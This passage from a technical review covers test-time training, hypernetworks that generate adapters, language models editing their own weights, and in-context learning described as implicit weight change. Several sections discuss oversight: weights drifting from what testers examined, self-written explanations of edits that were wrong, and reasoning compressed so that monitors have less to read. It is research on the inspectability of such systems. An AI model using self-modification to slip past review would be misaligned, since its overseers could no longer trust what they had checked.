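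Tang and colleagues offer an explanation for why deeper memories fail. If one of two successive matrices doubles and the other halves, the memory computes the same function, but the next gradient step changes that function differently. Training therefore has to find a good balance between the matrices as well as good contents. But Sun and colleagues got lower perplexity from the deeper TTT-MLP than from TTT-Linear at every model size, and the advantage grew on longer texts. They computed gradients every 16 tokens, which may partly explain the different results.

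The best layers from these tests performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet. At 1.45 billion parameters, one of them had a loss of 2.315, compared with 2.304 for Gated DeltaNet, and averaged 56.4% on multiple-choice tests, compared with 56.3%. It scored 33% on extracting facts from a text, while Gated DeltaNet scored 37% and an ordinary transformer scored 65%.

### End-to-end training on the next token

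In all these layers, the inner loss measures how well a memory maps keys to values, and only the outer loop connects that loss to predicting text. Tandon and colleagues removed the separate losses. Their End-to-End TTT model reads 1,000 tokens, computes the ordinary next-token loss on them, and takes one gradient step on the changeable MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Attention covers the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model can still use text it has not yet trained on. All other weights stay fixed, because updating the attention or normalisation layers made the outer loop unstable.

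Dynamic evaluation, an older method, also trains a language model on the text it is processing, but without an outer loop to prepare the starting weights for these updates. Tandon and colleagues compared training with and without the outer loop in a small transformer that has no attention and so, without updates, predicts from only the latest token. Dynamic evaluation helped only slightly. With starting weights prepared by the outer loop, the same kind of update did almost as well as full attention over 128 tokens.

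"End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context" also tests the change of objective from key-value to next-token training directly. In a 760-million-parameter model, attention alone had a loss of 2.827 on texts of 8,000 tokens. Key-value training reduced it to 2.818, and next-token training to 2.806. The differences are small, but the attention window already covered the whole text. With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, End-to-End TTT predicted text slightly better than full attention and processed it 2.7 times as fast. However, training the model on texts of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

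Remembering the text explains only part of that result, because the model already beat full attention within the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because its starting weights only have to suit the next stretch of text, rather than everything that might follow, as ordinary weights do. But when the model had to find a particular string in 128,000 tokens, it succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 64% to 99% for full attention.

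The end-to-end update has no explicit keys and values to inspect. Each token still contributes a rank-1 change to each matrix, formed from the activation entering that matrix and an error signal backpropagated from the output. However, higher attention layers also pass back errors from later tokens, so the change at one position may partly serve to predict a word hundreds of tokens later.

The model also trains on its own output. After every 1,000 tokens it generates, it takes a gradient step on them, including any mistakes. Tandon and colleagues found no obvious harm over 8,000 generated tokens, but they tested only base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or carry out tasks.

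### Updating an existing model in place

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns part of an existing model into fast weights, so developers who already have a good model don't have to train a new one. The fast weights are the last matrix of the MLP in every sixth layer. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, these matrices contain about 150 million of the 4 billion parameters.

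The MLP's internal activations serve as keys. The layer computes the values from neighbouring tokens, including later ones, so that the memory stores what tends to follow a given context. The inner loss is a dot product, so each chunk adds a plain sum of v kᵀ terms to the original matrix. The new components initially produce values of zero, so the model behaves exactly as before. It learns to use the updates during continued training on about 35 billion tokens.

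Feng and colleagues gave an unmodified copy the same continued training and compared the two on RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks in long texts. The in-place version scored 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and 77.0% at 128,000, while the unmodified copy scored 74.3% and 74.8%. At 4,000 tokens, the in-place version was half a point worse. Two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, also improved by 2 to 3 points at 64,000 tokens.

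With the dot-product loss, the weights at any moment are the original matrix plus the updates from earlier chunks. Researchers interpreting the model can therefore subtract a single chunk's update exactly, though not its indirect effects on later updates. Feng and colleagues cap the size of each update in the 4-billion-parameter model to stop their sum from growing without limit on long texts.

### One memory for all layers

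In most designs, each layer has its own fast weights. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has all layers share a pool of small networks, 48 of them in a model with 124 million parameters and 96 in one with 760 million. For each read or write, every attention head in every layer picks one network from the pool. All layers write to the pool together after each chunk of 4,096 tokens.

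This lets an early layer read what a late layer wrote in the previous chunk, whereas within a forward pass, a transformer's early layers can't use what its late layers compute. Cai and colleagues found that a related model, which draws objects from new angles, depends on such routes. Blocking layer 3 from reading what layer 8 had written reduced image quality by 0.69 decibels, while blocking any layer from reading its own writes reduced it by at most 0.06. Anyone tracing a circuit through such a model has to look for connections from late layers in one chunk to early layers in the next.

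The benefit for language is less certain. Sharing the memory raised the average RULER score from 12.8% to 15.5% in the smaller model and from 25.7% to 27.9% in the larger one. But almost all the larger model's gain came from texts of about 4,000 tokens, which fit into the first chunk, before the memory has changed, so better starting weights probably explain that gain. The smaller model improved at every length, yet blocking all writes to its memory raised its loss by only 0.008.

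### Fine-tuning a finished model on its input

Fine-tuning a finished model requires no special layer. An operator chooses some parameters, builds a small training set from the input, and takes as many gradient steps as seem useful. A common way to train fewer parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 reduces the number of trained parameters from 16.8 million to 131,072.

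The training examples can come from several places. Dynamic evaluation uses the text itself. An approach dating back to the 1970s finds the items in the original training data that most resemble the new input and trains on those. For ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on altered versions of those examples. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generates its own practice problems.

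These methods can change a model more than a TTT layer can, because they may update any parameter and train on the same example many times. Without an outer loop, the model has not been trained to preserve its other abilities or the behaviour it learned in safety training while its weights change.

### How much changes, and for how long

| Design | Weights that change | Update | Return to the starting weights |
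|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | One matrix or two-layer network per head | Every token, with new gradients every 16 | Each new sequence |
| Titans | A memory network, plus its momentum | Every token | – |
| LaCT | Three matrices per head | Every 512 to 4,096 tokens | Each new sequence |
| End-to-End TTT | One MLP in each block of the last quarter (88 million of 760 million parameters) | Every 1,000 tokens, read or generated | Each new sequence |
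| In-Place TTT | One MLP matrix in every sixth layer (about 150 million of 4 billion) | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens | Each new document |
| Universal TTT | 48 or 96 small networks shared by all layers | Every 4,096 tokens | Each new sequence |
| Fine-tuning on the input | Any parameters, or a low-rank add-on | Any number of steps before the answer | Usually after each answer |

By convention, the surrounding software resets the weights at the start of each new sequence, but the layers would keep working without the reset. The operator also decides what counts as a new sequence. In the experiments, it was usually a new book or web page. If an agent works on one task for a week, the same rule could let a week of updates accumulate, many of them from text that the agent wrote itself.

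## Hypernetworks and models that edit their own parameters

Test-time training changes weights through a series of gradient steps, but weights can also change all at once. A second network can take a document as input and output the whole weight change. A language model can also work out a change by reasoning and write it into a copy of itself with a few lines of code.

### Networks that generate weights

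A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. The name comes from a 2016 paper by Ha, Dai and Le. *HyperZip* (2026) gives the general form as

Δθ = h_φ(z)

where z is an input such as a document, Δθ is the change to the other network's weights, and φ stands for the hypernetwork's own weights. Ordinary training adjusts only φ. This makes φ slow weights and Δθ fast weights, which is also how *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes them.

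Schmidhuber's 1991 slow network also computed weight changes for another network, but made them in a series of small writes. A hypernetwork usually reads the whole input first and outputs the complete change, which stays fixed while the model answers. *Generative Adapter* (2024) falls between the two because it updates the generated weights as a text arrives in chunks.

A large language model has too many weights for another network to output one by one. Most hypernetworks for language models therefore generate only the two thin matrices of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), B and A, and leave the original matrix W frozen:

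W′ = W + B A

If B has r columns and A has r rows, B A is a sum of r terms, each a column of B times the corresponding row of A. Each term has the same form as a fast-weight write v kᵀ, so generating a rank-8 adapter amounts to making eight writes to the frozen matrix.

### From a text to an adapter

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork that lets a model answer questions about a document without having it in its context. It works as follows:

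1. The frozen language model reads the document, and the hypernetwork receives the activations that enter each layer.
2. For each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to these activations. The result is always eight vectors, however long the document is.
3. The hypernetwork turns each vector into one column of B and one row of A. The adapter changes the last matrix of the layer's MLP.
4. If the document is long, the hypernetwork processes it in chunks and generates a rank-8 adapter for each. The model uses the sum of their products.

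The hypernetwork is trained by context distillation. For many documents, the language model answers questions with the document in its context. Training then adjusts the hypernetwork until the model gives nearly the same probabilities with the adapter instead of the document, as measured by the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

In one test, the model had to report a four-digit number hidden in filler text. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the base model's limit of 8,000. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the adapter needed under 50 megabytes of extra memory, while keeping the text in the model's context needed over 12 gigabytes. But the hypernetwork was trained only on texts containing such a number, so it could have learned to find that one sentence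 and ignore the rest.

Ordinary questions are a better test of how much information an adapter stores. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, a model with a generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. It scored roughly as well when it instead read the passage after a text-compression tool had deleted 60% of it. Generating the adapter took less than a second.

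*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. With a generated adapter and an empty context, the model predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens. However, the test supplied the correct preceding text at every step, and the base model already predicted about 63% of the tokens that way. If the errors fell at random, the model would reproduce 20 tokens in a row only about 4% of the time.

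An earlier system, Text-to-LoRA, generates an adapter from a description of a task (*PRISP*, 2026). It did worse than Doc-to-LoRA on reading comprehension, but it had not been trained to store documents. Cohen and Shapira (2026), in *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, tested a similar generator on the task it was built for. From a one-paragraph description, it generated weight changes for a 2-billion-parameter model, which raised the score on 59 of 75 benchmarks and lowered it on 8. On one test with pairs of sentences, the score rose from 50% to 91%. Cohen and Shapira attribute such gains to correcting tendencies that interfere with a task, such as favouring one answer option or writing too much.

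### Revising the generated weights during a session

*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (2026) proposes revising the generated weights throughout a conversation. A compact code determines which low-rank change the hypernetwork generates. The system keeps a probability distribution over possible codes, updates it as new information arrives, and regenerates the weights from it. If a user corrected a delivery date, the correction would shift the distribution, and newly generated weights would replace the old ones. A fast-weight layer would instead write the correction into the existing matrix.

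The name refers to the number of different weight sets the hypernetwork could generate. The system stores no more parameters than before, and anything it retains only in these weights has to fit into the distribution over codes.

According to the proposal, keeping session information in the weights instead of the prompt saves computation over repeated use, leaves the context window free, lasts from one turn to the next and can generalise better. The abstract describes a protocol for testing this against prompting and retrieval, but reports no results. Doc-to-LoRA's results support the saving in memory for weights generated once, but don't test repeated revision. On SQuAD, the generated weights did worse than the text itself, so better generalisation is far from certain.

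Two other systems revise generated adapters. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent repeatedly updates its weights in response to written feedback from a supervisor. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) generates an adapter from a stream of past sessions and combines it with a separate system for looking up individual events. The adapter's weights are meant to last beyond a single episode.

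### A matrix that writes to itself

In all these designs, a frozen part of the system computes the changes to another part. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, removed this division within a layer. Apart from functions that keep the numbers in range, their layer computes

[y, q, k, β] = W_(t−1) x

W_t = W_(t−1) + β (W_(t−1) q − W_(t−1) k) kᵀ

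One matrix turns the input x into the layer's output y, a query q, a key k and a write strength. The delta rule then updates the matrix, using what the matrix returns for q as the new value. Each write therefore moves what the matrix returns for k towards that value. If x and y each have 128 numbers, the matrix has 385 rows, and a write can change any of them, including the rows that will compute the next key or write strength.

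Training sets only the initial value of the layer's matrix, W_0. Frozen matrices no longer determine how each token updates it, so token 40 may change how the layer stores token 400. The only remaining distinction between slow and fast weights is between W_0 and the matrix's later values during an episode. Anyone with W_0 and the input can still replay every step, and the rest of the network stays frozen.

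On standard tests of learning image categories from a few examples, the self-referential layer performed about as well as a DeltaNet. On one of them, it scored 61.4% and the DeltaNet scored 62.7%. Irie and colleagues then switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through a sequence. On the photographs, the self-referential layer averaged 53.3% and the DeltaNet 50.4%. This suggests that changing the write rule helps when the task changes, although the advantage is small.

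### A language model edits a copy of itself

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (early November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could improve a much smaller model by editing its weights directly. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Cohen and Shapira point out that the edit stopped a loop and didn't teach the model any mathematics. The share of answers that reached the token limit without a final answer fell from 93% to 33%.

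Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model do this to itself. The model was Qwen3.5-27B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in 48 of its 64 layers. It received its own graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics and a Python session in which it could read and replace weights. It could also request 20 runs of the model under study, to read internal activations or to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds. The software blocked gradients, optimisers, edits to the input embedding, the final normalisation or the output layer, and edits that only rescaled a whole matrix.

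In one session, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the practice answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model's diagnosis was "my reasoning is sound but I'm too verbose". It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and edited layers 56 and 48, where the two differed strongly, but its tests showed that most of these edits made things worse. It then moved to layer 8 and averaged the activations of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. The difference between the averages gave a direction u of length 1. The edit was

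W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

which removes 5% of whatever the matrix W writes along u. The model applied it to the two matrices through which layer 8 adds its results to the activations. This is a rank-1 change to each matrix.

Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. The larger gain of 6.6 points came from a different edit. Fan and colleagues ran eight more sessions in which the software tested each finished edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted nothing in five of these sessions, and the table includes the other three.

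| Session | Edit | Gain in the check, in points | Accuracy on the 490 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | – | – | 57.2% |
| Earlier session | Weaken one direction by 5% in layer 8 | – | 58.3% |
| 1 | Raise the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract five times the component along one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | 63.8% |

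The time-step bias helps set the forget gates, and raising it makes old content fade faster. The most successful edit therefore changed slow weights that control how long the fast weights last. Session 2's edit subtracted five times the component along a direction, which reversed that component and made it four times as large instead of just removing it.

The gain of 6.6 points is well beyond chance, but it probably has little to do with better mathematics. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose. Only 5.6% of the unedited model's answers ended in a loop, so most of its unfinished answers were just long, and a higher token limit might have let the model finish some of them correctly without any edit. Session 8's edit also applies a single number everywhere, and a person might have found that number by trying a few values.

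Fan and colleagues also describe accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on each other. If session 8 had come first and session 1 last, accuracy would have ended at 57.8%.

The controls are fairly strong. The researchers fixed the 490 problems and the statistical test in advance, and the results stayed significant when they excluded the eight problems that resembled practice questions. In the earlier sessions, nothing prevented the model's code from opening other files, so they checked all 573 code runs and found none that had opened the held-out problems or a clean copy of the weights. The eight later sessions ran in a sealed environment.

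### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of its weights. Noise at 60 times the spread had barely affected the model, but this copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

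The model divided the largest weight in each matrix by the median. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for the others it checked. The model then capped the weights in the damaged matrix, and in 19 matrices in early layers, at 15 times the median. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image tasks that no session had included, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

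The model made the noise small enough to be mostly harmless, but it did not recover the lost values, since the repaired rows bear no resemblance to the originals. This makes the improvement on images less surprising, because the noise had disrupted everything the copy did. Repairing only the damaged matrix would have worked better. When Fan and colleagues tested that part of the edit by itself, the copy solved 55% of the mathematics problems. With only the other 19 changes, it solved just one problem.

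Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model never made an edit, and 90% of its attempts to run code on its own weights ended in an error. The 4-billion-parameter model tested edits to itself 17 times, and the edited version solved nothing in any test. It kept adding changes anyway, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted random changes that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

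Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair experiment supports this because all four models worked under the same rules, though each had only one attempt. The evidence for self-improvement is weaker because the smaller models had to work with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, which made every test slow. With that limit, the 27-billion-parameter model also failed to find an edit worth keeping, and it succeeded only in sessions with the shorter limit.

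### Is an edit between answers a change during inference?

The 27-billion-parameter model edited a copy of its weights, not the weights it was running on. Researchers then used the copy to generate new answers. The copy's weights stayed fixed while it generated each answer, except for the usual fast weights in the Gated DeltaNet layers. The edit was therefore not a change during inference, and the parameters it altered don't count as fast weights.

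Researchers can trace circuits in an edited model as they would in any other frozen model. The same is true when an adapter is generated from a document before the first question.

Episode length matters more for oversight than answer length, because an agent's task may involve hundreds of answers. If the agent's software loaded an edited copy of the model after the fiftieth answer, the parameters would change mid-task. Fan and colleagues suggest that a robot could act with fixed weights and rewrite itself between episodes. Even on that schedule, the model in use would drift away from the one that testers had examined.

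### What researchers can inspect

A hypernetwork's own weights are frozen after training, so researchers can study it before release. They can also give it two documents that differ in one sentence and compare the adapters it generates. Some designs limit the weight changes a hypernetwork can produce. *HyperThink* (2026) restricts them to a finite set of reusable patterns, which someone could in principle catalogue in advance. But it uses the generated change to replace a long written chain of reasoning, so a monitor has less text to read.

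Researchers can also inspect the generated weights. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), the hypernetwork outputs a complete small network that works without the hypernetwork and can be studied separately. Doc-to-LoRA computes each chunk's adapter independently, so researchers can remove one chunk's contribution exactly, without affecting later updates as they would in test-time training. Isolating the contribution of part of a chunk is much harder, because eight terms per layer have to represent up to 8,000 tokens. The self-referential matrix is even harder to analyze, because each write may have changed the rule for the next one.

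A model that edits itself by reasoning also leaves code and an explanation. The code shows exactly which numbers changed, but the explanation may be wrong. During the repair, the model wrote that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers", when it was confined to one matrix. In the layer-8 session, the same diagnosis of excessive reasoning led to several harmful edits before it led to a useful one. The model's explanation for session 8 was that faster forgetting keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. The fall in unfinished answers fits this explanation, but would also fit any other change that shortened the answers.

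## Whether an ordinary transformer also changes its weights

An ordinary transformer has no fast weights. Its MLP matrices are the same at the end of a conversation as at the start. But it can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and some researchers describe this in-context learning as a hidden change to the weights. If they are right, every language model in use rewrites its own weights, and networks that do so are not a special class.

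### A context as a change to one matrix

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, gave this idea an exact form. In a transformer block, attention combines the current token with the context, and the MLP multiplies the result by its first matrix, W. Let a be the attention output for the token alone, and a + d the output when the context is present. With the context, the MLP therefore computes

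W (a + d) = W a + W d

Without the context, the MLP receives only a. To get the same result, W needs a change ΔW that turns a into the missing term, W d. One such change is

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², applying the new matrix to a gives

(W + ΔW) a = W a + W d = W (a + d)

The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output. This requires only that a is not zero. ΔW has rank 1, like the update v kᵀ that a fast-weight layer writes. W + ΔW is an example of effective weights, the parameters that would reproduce a model's current behaviour if the context were removed.

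Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), a is (1, 1) and d is (2, 0). With the context, the MLP computes W (3, 1) = (3, 5). Without it, W a is (1, 3), so (2, 2) is missing. The formula gives a ΔW whose four entries are all 1. The new matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (2, 3), and it maps a to (3, 5).

A real block also adds the attention output directly to its result, bypassing the MLP. Changing W can't replace d on that path, so Dherin and colleagues also add d to the MLP's final bias, a vector of constants. This part of the update is a difference between two activations, relabelled as a parameter.

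### Tests and extensions

Dherin and colleagues checked the result on small transformers they had trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. In a ten-layer model, the blocks' outputs with the context matched their outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million. The equality follows from algebra, so this match mostly confirms that the code was correct.

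Two other experiments tested properties that the algebra doesn't guarantee. In a single-layer model, the implied weight change pointed in much the same direction as the change from fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error similarly. The implied changes also shrank towards zero as the model read more examples. When the researchers replaced attention with an older kind of recurrent layer, the changes never converged.

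The main theorem dealt with the last token of the prompt. In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour's *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* extended it to every token position, to any block and to the arrangement of normalisation layers that most language models use. Each position gets its own weight change. They too tested only small models on linear regression.

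In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) covered designs such as Gemma and Llama, which have no biases to absorb d. In Gemma, they changed two MLP matrices and a vector that scales the MLP's output, one layer after another. They gave Gemma 3 a prompt asking for a Martian weather forecast by an annoyed robot, and compared it with a copy that had changed weights and no prompt. At 32-bit precision, both produced the same token every time. At 16-bit precision, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

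### Does every transformer rewrite its weights?

Written out, the argument that it does has three premises:

1. For any context and query, some change to the MLP's weights would have the same effect as the context.
2. If processing a context has the same effect as changing the weights, then it changes the weights, at least implicitly.
3. Language models process a context whenever they are in use.

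Dherin and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that the weights do not change but the output is the same as if they had. But they also suggest that this mechanism may be the reason language models can learn in context. The first premise is proved, apart from a few exceptional cases, and the third is obvious, so whether the argument holds depends on the second.

ΔW depends on the query as well as the context. If another query in the example has an attention output of (1, −1) and the context adds the same d, the correct result is W (3, −1) = (3, 1). The changed matrix instead gives (1, −1), the same result as the original W without any context, because ΔW has no effect on vectors at right angles to a. So no single updated model has absorbed the context. Goldwaser and colleagues recompute every change for each new token. They first run the original model with the full context and record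 each layer's output, so they derive the effective weights from a result the model has already computed in the usual way.

The equality doesn't determine which weights a context changed, because many different changes satisfy it, even for one query. A matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (2, 0) also turns a into the missing (2, 2). Dherin and colleagues prove that their ΔW is the smallest possible change to W, which makes it a natural choice, but nothing in the model singles it out. The changes can also be made in different parts of the model. Goldwaser and colleagues note that changing the last layer alone could in theory reproduce the effect of the entire context, and that they spread the changes over all layers partly to keep each one small. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, instead fitted changes to the matrices that produce attention's output. These changes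 only approximate the effect of the examples, but accuracy on 12 classification tests was comparable to having the examples in the prompt.

The most serious difficulty is that the derivation assumes so little that it works for any layer whose output depends on a context, whether the weights are trained or random. For example, a machine that multiplies its input by 3 turns 2 into 6 and 5 into 15. One could say that when someone enters 5, the machine still receives 2 but has changed its multiplier to 7.5, which gives the correct output but explains nothing about the machine.

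Some of the extensions have the same oddity. In Innocenti and Achour's formula for an earlier position in the text, the block receives the last token instead of the token at that position, and the weight change makes up for the difference between the two. In GPT-J, the MLP runs in parallel with attention and doesn't receive its output, so the context has no effect on what the MLP in that block computes. Goldwaser and colleagues' formula still expresses attention's whole contribution as a change to the MLP's weights.

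Dherin and colleagues regard this generality as a discovery. They think in-context learning may have less to do with attention than with the ability of ordinary networks to turn a changed input into changed weights. But networks that learn nothing from their context also have that ability, so it can't explain why some networks learn from context and others don't. The second premise therefore looks wrong. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence does not show that a transformer carries out such a learning algorithm.

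### What the equality is useful for

One argument that this view is useful is that it might explain why some model edits work. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed "steering vector" to its activations, or change a fact it has learned by making a rank-1 edit to an MLP matrix. Dherin and colleagues point out that the two parts of their update have these same two forms. They also propose tracking the implied updates while a model generates text, as a possible early warning of hallucinations, but they haven't tested this.

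A more practical use is to look for one change that works for many queries. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) run a model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, then calculate the single matrix change that best fits all of them. For the two queries above, this method would give the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (2, 0), which produces the right result for both. They tried it on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

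| Task | Accuracy with the instruction in the prompt | Accuracy with changed weights and no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 8 invented pairs | 100% | 99% |
| Look up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

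Recall of the invented pairs dropped significantly when the questions were worded differently from the examples used to calculate the change. These results are more informative than the exact equality because they could have turned out otherwise. They suggest that an instruction like "add these numbers" affects many queries in a similar way, so a fixed change can replace it, while a prompt full of separate facts is harder to compress.

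### In-context learning as gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) makes an earlier and more specific claim, that one linear-attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. The prompt contains several examples, each an input and its answer, followed by a new input. A separate linear model could learn from these examples by gradient descent. As in test-time training, if that model starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on the squared error, it gives the same output for the new input as linear attention does with the example inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query.

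To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear-attention layers on random regression problems. The resulting weights matched their construction after a simple rescaling. This is much better evidence than an algebraic equality, since training could have found a different solution. Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and behaved like a variant of gradient descent that also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

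Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method rather than gradient descent, which makes less use of curvature. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* tests transformers on data unlike their training data and questions whether they learn any standard method.

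In this theory, the weights that change belong to a small regression model that exists only in the transformer's activations. In 2023, Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the language model itself. Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). They measured whether examples in a prompt shift the attention outputs in the same direction as fine-tuning on those examples, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Averaged over five datasets, a trained model scored about 0.09, and so did an untrained one, which can't learn in context. On a second measure, based on which tokens the model attends to, the trained model scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.15.

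Deutch and colleagues also found that when a model reads examples, each layer receives information only from earlier layers, whereas during fine-tuning it receives error signals from later layers as well. A version of gradient descent without these backward signals resembled in-context learning more closely, but the scores remained low.

The evidence for the theory gets weaker as models become more realistic. Von Oswald and colleagues found a looser match in models with softmax attention and normalisation, and they describe their findings as restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such models are trained directly on the kind of task they are later tested on, while language models learn from ordinary text. They also found that LLaMa-7B's predictions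 depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. This rules out only the version of the theory in which gradient descent uses the average error over all examples, because gradient steps on one example at a time also depend on order.

They also object that von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built key and query matrices consist almost entirely of zeros, unlike those in LLaMa. This objection is less convincing, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and matrices with far fewer zeros can have the same product.

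Newer versions of the theory have similar limits. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They show that attention can combine these the way a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does, but the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. Dherin and colleagues also write their sequence of implied weight changes as gradient descent, for any kind of attention. However, they construct a new loss for each step from the weight change they want to explain, and any sequence of weight changes could be described that way. Gradient descent remains one of several hypotheses about how large language models learn in context. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside Bayesian inference and attention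 heads that continue repeated text.

### Stored weights and effective weights

A linear-attention layer stores its fast-weight matrix W_t in memory and uses the same matrix for whatever query comes next. An operator can save the matrix, load it into another session, edit it or reset it to zero, and the model's later answers will change as a result. An ordinary transformer doesn't store its effective weights. They are hypothetical weights defined for one query, and the computer doesn't calculate them unless a researcher programs it to.

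In an ordinary transformer, the cache is what an operator can save, edit or reset. Deleting one token's entry may alter the effective weights for every later query, but the MLP matrices stay as they were when testers examined them, so anyone tracing a circuit can treat them as fixed. In-Place Test-Time Training, by contrast, changes some of the MLP matrices in memory after each chunk of text.

Effective weights can become real ones if someone calculates them and installs them in the model, as Mazzawi and colleagues did with their fixed changes. The change then affects every query, including those for which it gives the wrong answer.

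## Whether test-time training stores and retrieves facts

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) argues that many test-time training (TTT) layers don't store facts under keys and retrieve them with queries, as the usual account holds. On the usual account, when a model with TTT layers reads a contract and later answers a question about the delivery date, a gradient step has stored the date in the fast weights under some key, and the question produces a query that retrieves it. To trace the fact, one would look for the write that stored it and the read that used it.

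### The usual account

According to NVIDIA, researchers commonly interpret the gradient steps as memorising key-value pairs in a layer's small inner model, for later retrieval. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) presents the same idea as a regression problem. After t tokens, the memory should be the function m that minimises

‖v_1 − m(k_1)‖² + ‖v_2 − m(k_2)‖² + … + ‖v_t − m(k_t)‖²

A query that resembles an earlier key should then return roughly that key's value. Linear attention, the delta rule and TTT layers differ in which functions they allow for m and in how they search for the minimum.

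If test-time training stores and retrieves facts, a lower inner loss should mean better recall, and reversing the gradient should ruin the memory. Queries should also resemble keys, since the inner model trains only on keys. Liu and colleagues tested these predictions and report that all three failed.

### Four findings against it

Most of the experiments used LaCT, which updates its fast weights once per large chunk of input and has a dot-product inner loss. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 760 million parameters and a smaller model that draws a scene from new viewpoints. They also tested ViTTT, an image classifier with TTT layers.

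| Version | Perplexity of the language model (lower is better) | Quality of the new views, in decibels | Accuracy of the image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent in the inner loop | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

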